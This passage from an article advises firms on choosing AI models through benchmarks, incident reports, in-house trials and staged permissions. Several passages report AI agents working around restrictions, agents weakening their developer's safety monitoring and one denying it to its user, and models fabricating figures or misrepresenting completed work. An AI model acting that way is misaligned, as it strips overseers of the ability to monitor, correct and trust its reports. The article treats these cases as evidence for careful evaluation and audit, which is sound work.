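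In the part where agents had to carry out tasks, the correlation across 13 teams was −0.13, with an interval from about −0.64 to +0.45, so Patel and colleagues treat it as only suggestive. Real work could also differ from both the visible and the hidden evaluations.

A benchmark that resembles the job seems to predict performance in that job better than a general one does. In *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026), ten models acted as managers of simulated bank call centres and forecast the effects of changes such as adding staff or introducing an AI voice agent. The models then made forecasts for 33 real changes at organisations, disguised to make the models less likely to recall the outcomes. The ranking from the simulated banks closely matched the ranking on the real changes, with 89% of pairs of models in the right order. LMArena's more general user votes put 60% of pairs in the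 right order, where chance would give 50%.

User votes, then, were a weak guide to how well models forecast business changes. They may be a better guide to whether staff will enjoy using a model, which is closer to what the voters were judging. Siddiqui and Perera also found an error that a ranking would not reveal, because every model made it. On average, the models all got the direction of each effect right but overestimated some of the effects. They put the rise in repeat calls caused by a voice agent at about five times its size in the simulation.

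### Incidents without usage totals

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that their models had done things nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes actions Claude took on real websites, mostly to work around a restriction instead of stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that one agent denied it when the user asked.

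Nobody was attacking these agents or trying to trick them. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. It evidently could not tell from its existing tests whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to avoid it, and it plans to build pairs of tests to find out.

Other failures would have looked like successes to the customer. In September, Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* described a model that could not find earnings figures for a county in California, so it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source. A firm's trial would catch this only if somebody checked the figures.

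In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the two companies' reports but took them as a sign of deep problems. Even one reported case proves that such failures can happen, but estimating how often they happen also requires the total number of jobs. OpenAI reports "several cases" in which agents started new jobs with monitoring turned off, which would be alarming if there were a thousand such jobs but less so if there were ten million.

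The number of reports also depends on how carefully a company looks. In this invented example, the safer developer reports four times as many incidents:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per job | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 25 |
| Share that staff notice | 25% | 80% |
| Reported incidents | 5 | 20 |

A buyer who counted reports would choose A over B, even though B has more reports because it has more customers and better monitoring. Audits in which a developer uses AI agents to look for failures have the same problem. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains that what these agents find depends on their access and resources, and does not show how common a problem is in real use.

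Incident reports are more useful to a buyer as a list of things to check. After reading about the invented earnings figures, for example, a firm could include questions in its trial that the material provided doesn't answer, and see which models respond that the answer is missing.

### What a buyer can do

A firm that already uses a model can copy OpenAI's simulation on a small scale. It would take a random sample of past jobs, cut each one off just before the old model responded, and have each candidate continue from there on copies of the files, with no access to live systems. Staff would then grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Every model gets the same work, and because the jobs are real, they contain fewer signs of a test.

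Measuring how often a model misrepresents its work takes a larger sample than most firms would expect. GPT-5.4 misrepresented the work it had completed in about 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies. At that rate, a firm would have to check about 1,150 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It would need about 10,600 replies from each of two models to reliably distinguish a rate of 65 per 100,000 from a rate of 207.

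An AI grader can do much of this checking, but the firm should have people regrade a sample. Patel and colleagues cite a benchmark on which AI judges' ratings had a reliability of 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for human experts on the same cases.

Since no affordable trial will reveal the rare failures, the firm also has to decide how much to entrust to the model at first. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes three stages for its own models (research, internal use and release to customers) and requires a safety review before each move to the next. A customer could likewise start with read-only access, then let the model draft changes for a person to approve, and only later let it act alone.

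A rule of thumb can help the firm decide when to move to the next stage. After *n* jobs without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the firm will accept an expected loss of up to $5 per job and a failure at the next stage would cost $500, the rate must be below 1%, which takes 300 jobs without a failure, or 3,000 if a failure would cost $5,000.

This works only if somebody checks those jobs and the later work is similar. Wider permissions make new failures possible, so a clean record with read-only access is weak evidence of how a model will behave once it can delete files. For the same reason, the firm should start counting again after a major upgrade.

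The firm can eventually use its logs to calculate the failure rates that public incident reports lack, because it knows how many jobs it assigned. It should check a random sample of jobs as well as those that drew complaints, because a well-hidden failure won't draw any. It should also keep the logs where the model can't alter them. It should not accept the model's own account of what it did, because the agent in the OpenAI case gave a false answer when its user asked directly.

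Outside experts with access to a developer's internal records could tell buyers things they would not learn from any trial. thezvi reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will put a team of six inside the company for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward), including failures that existing tests may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and its work is the closest of the four to the buyer's question.

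These arrangements have limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired see the terms as a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz agrees that the access falls well short of that pledge, and adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. But he considers all four credible and is glad the work is happening.

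When the reports appear, a buyer should give as much attention to the section on what the assessors could not examine as to the conclusions. Apollo has promised to include such a section. Its four months run until about March 2027, so a firm choosing a model in December 2026 will have to decide without Apollo's report.
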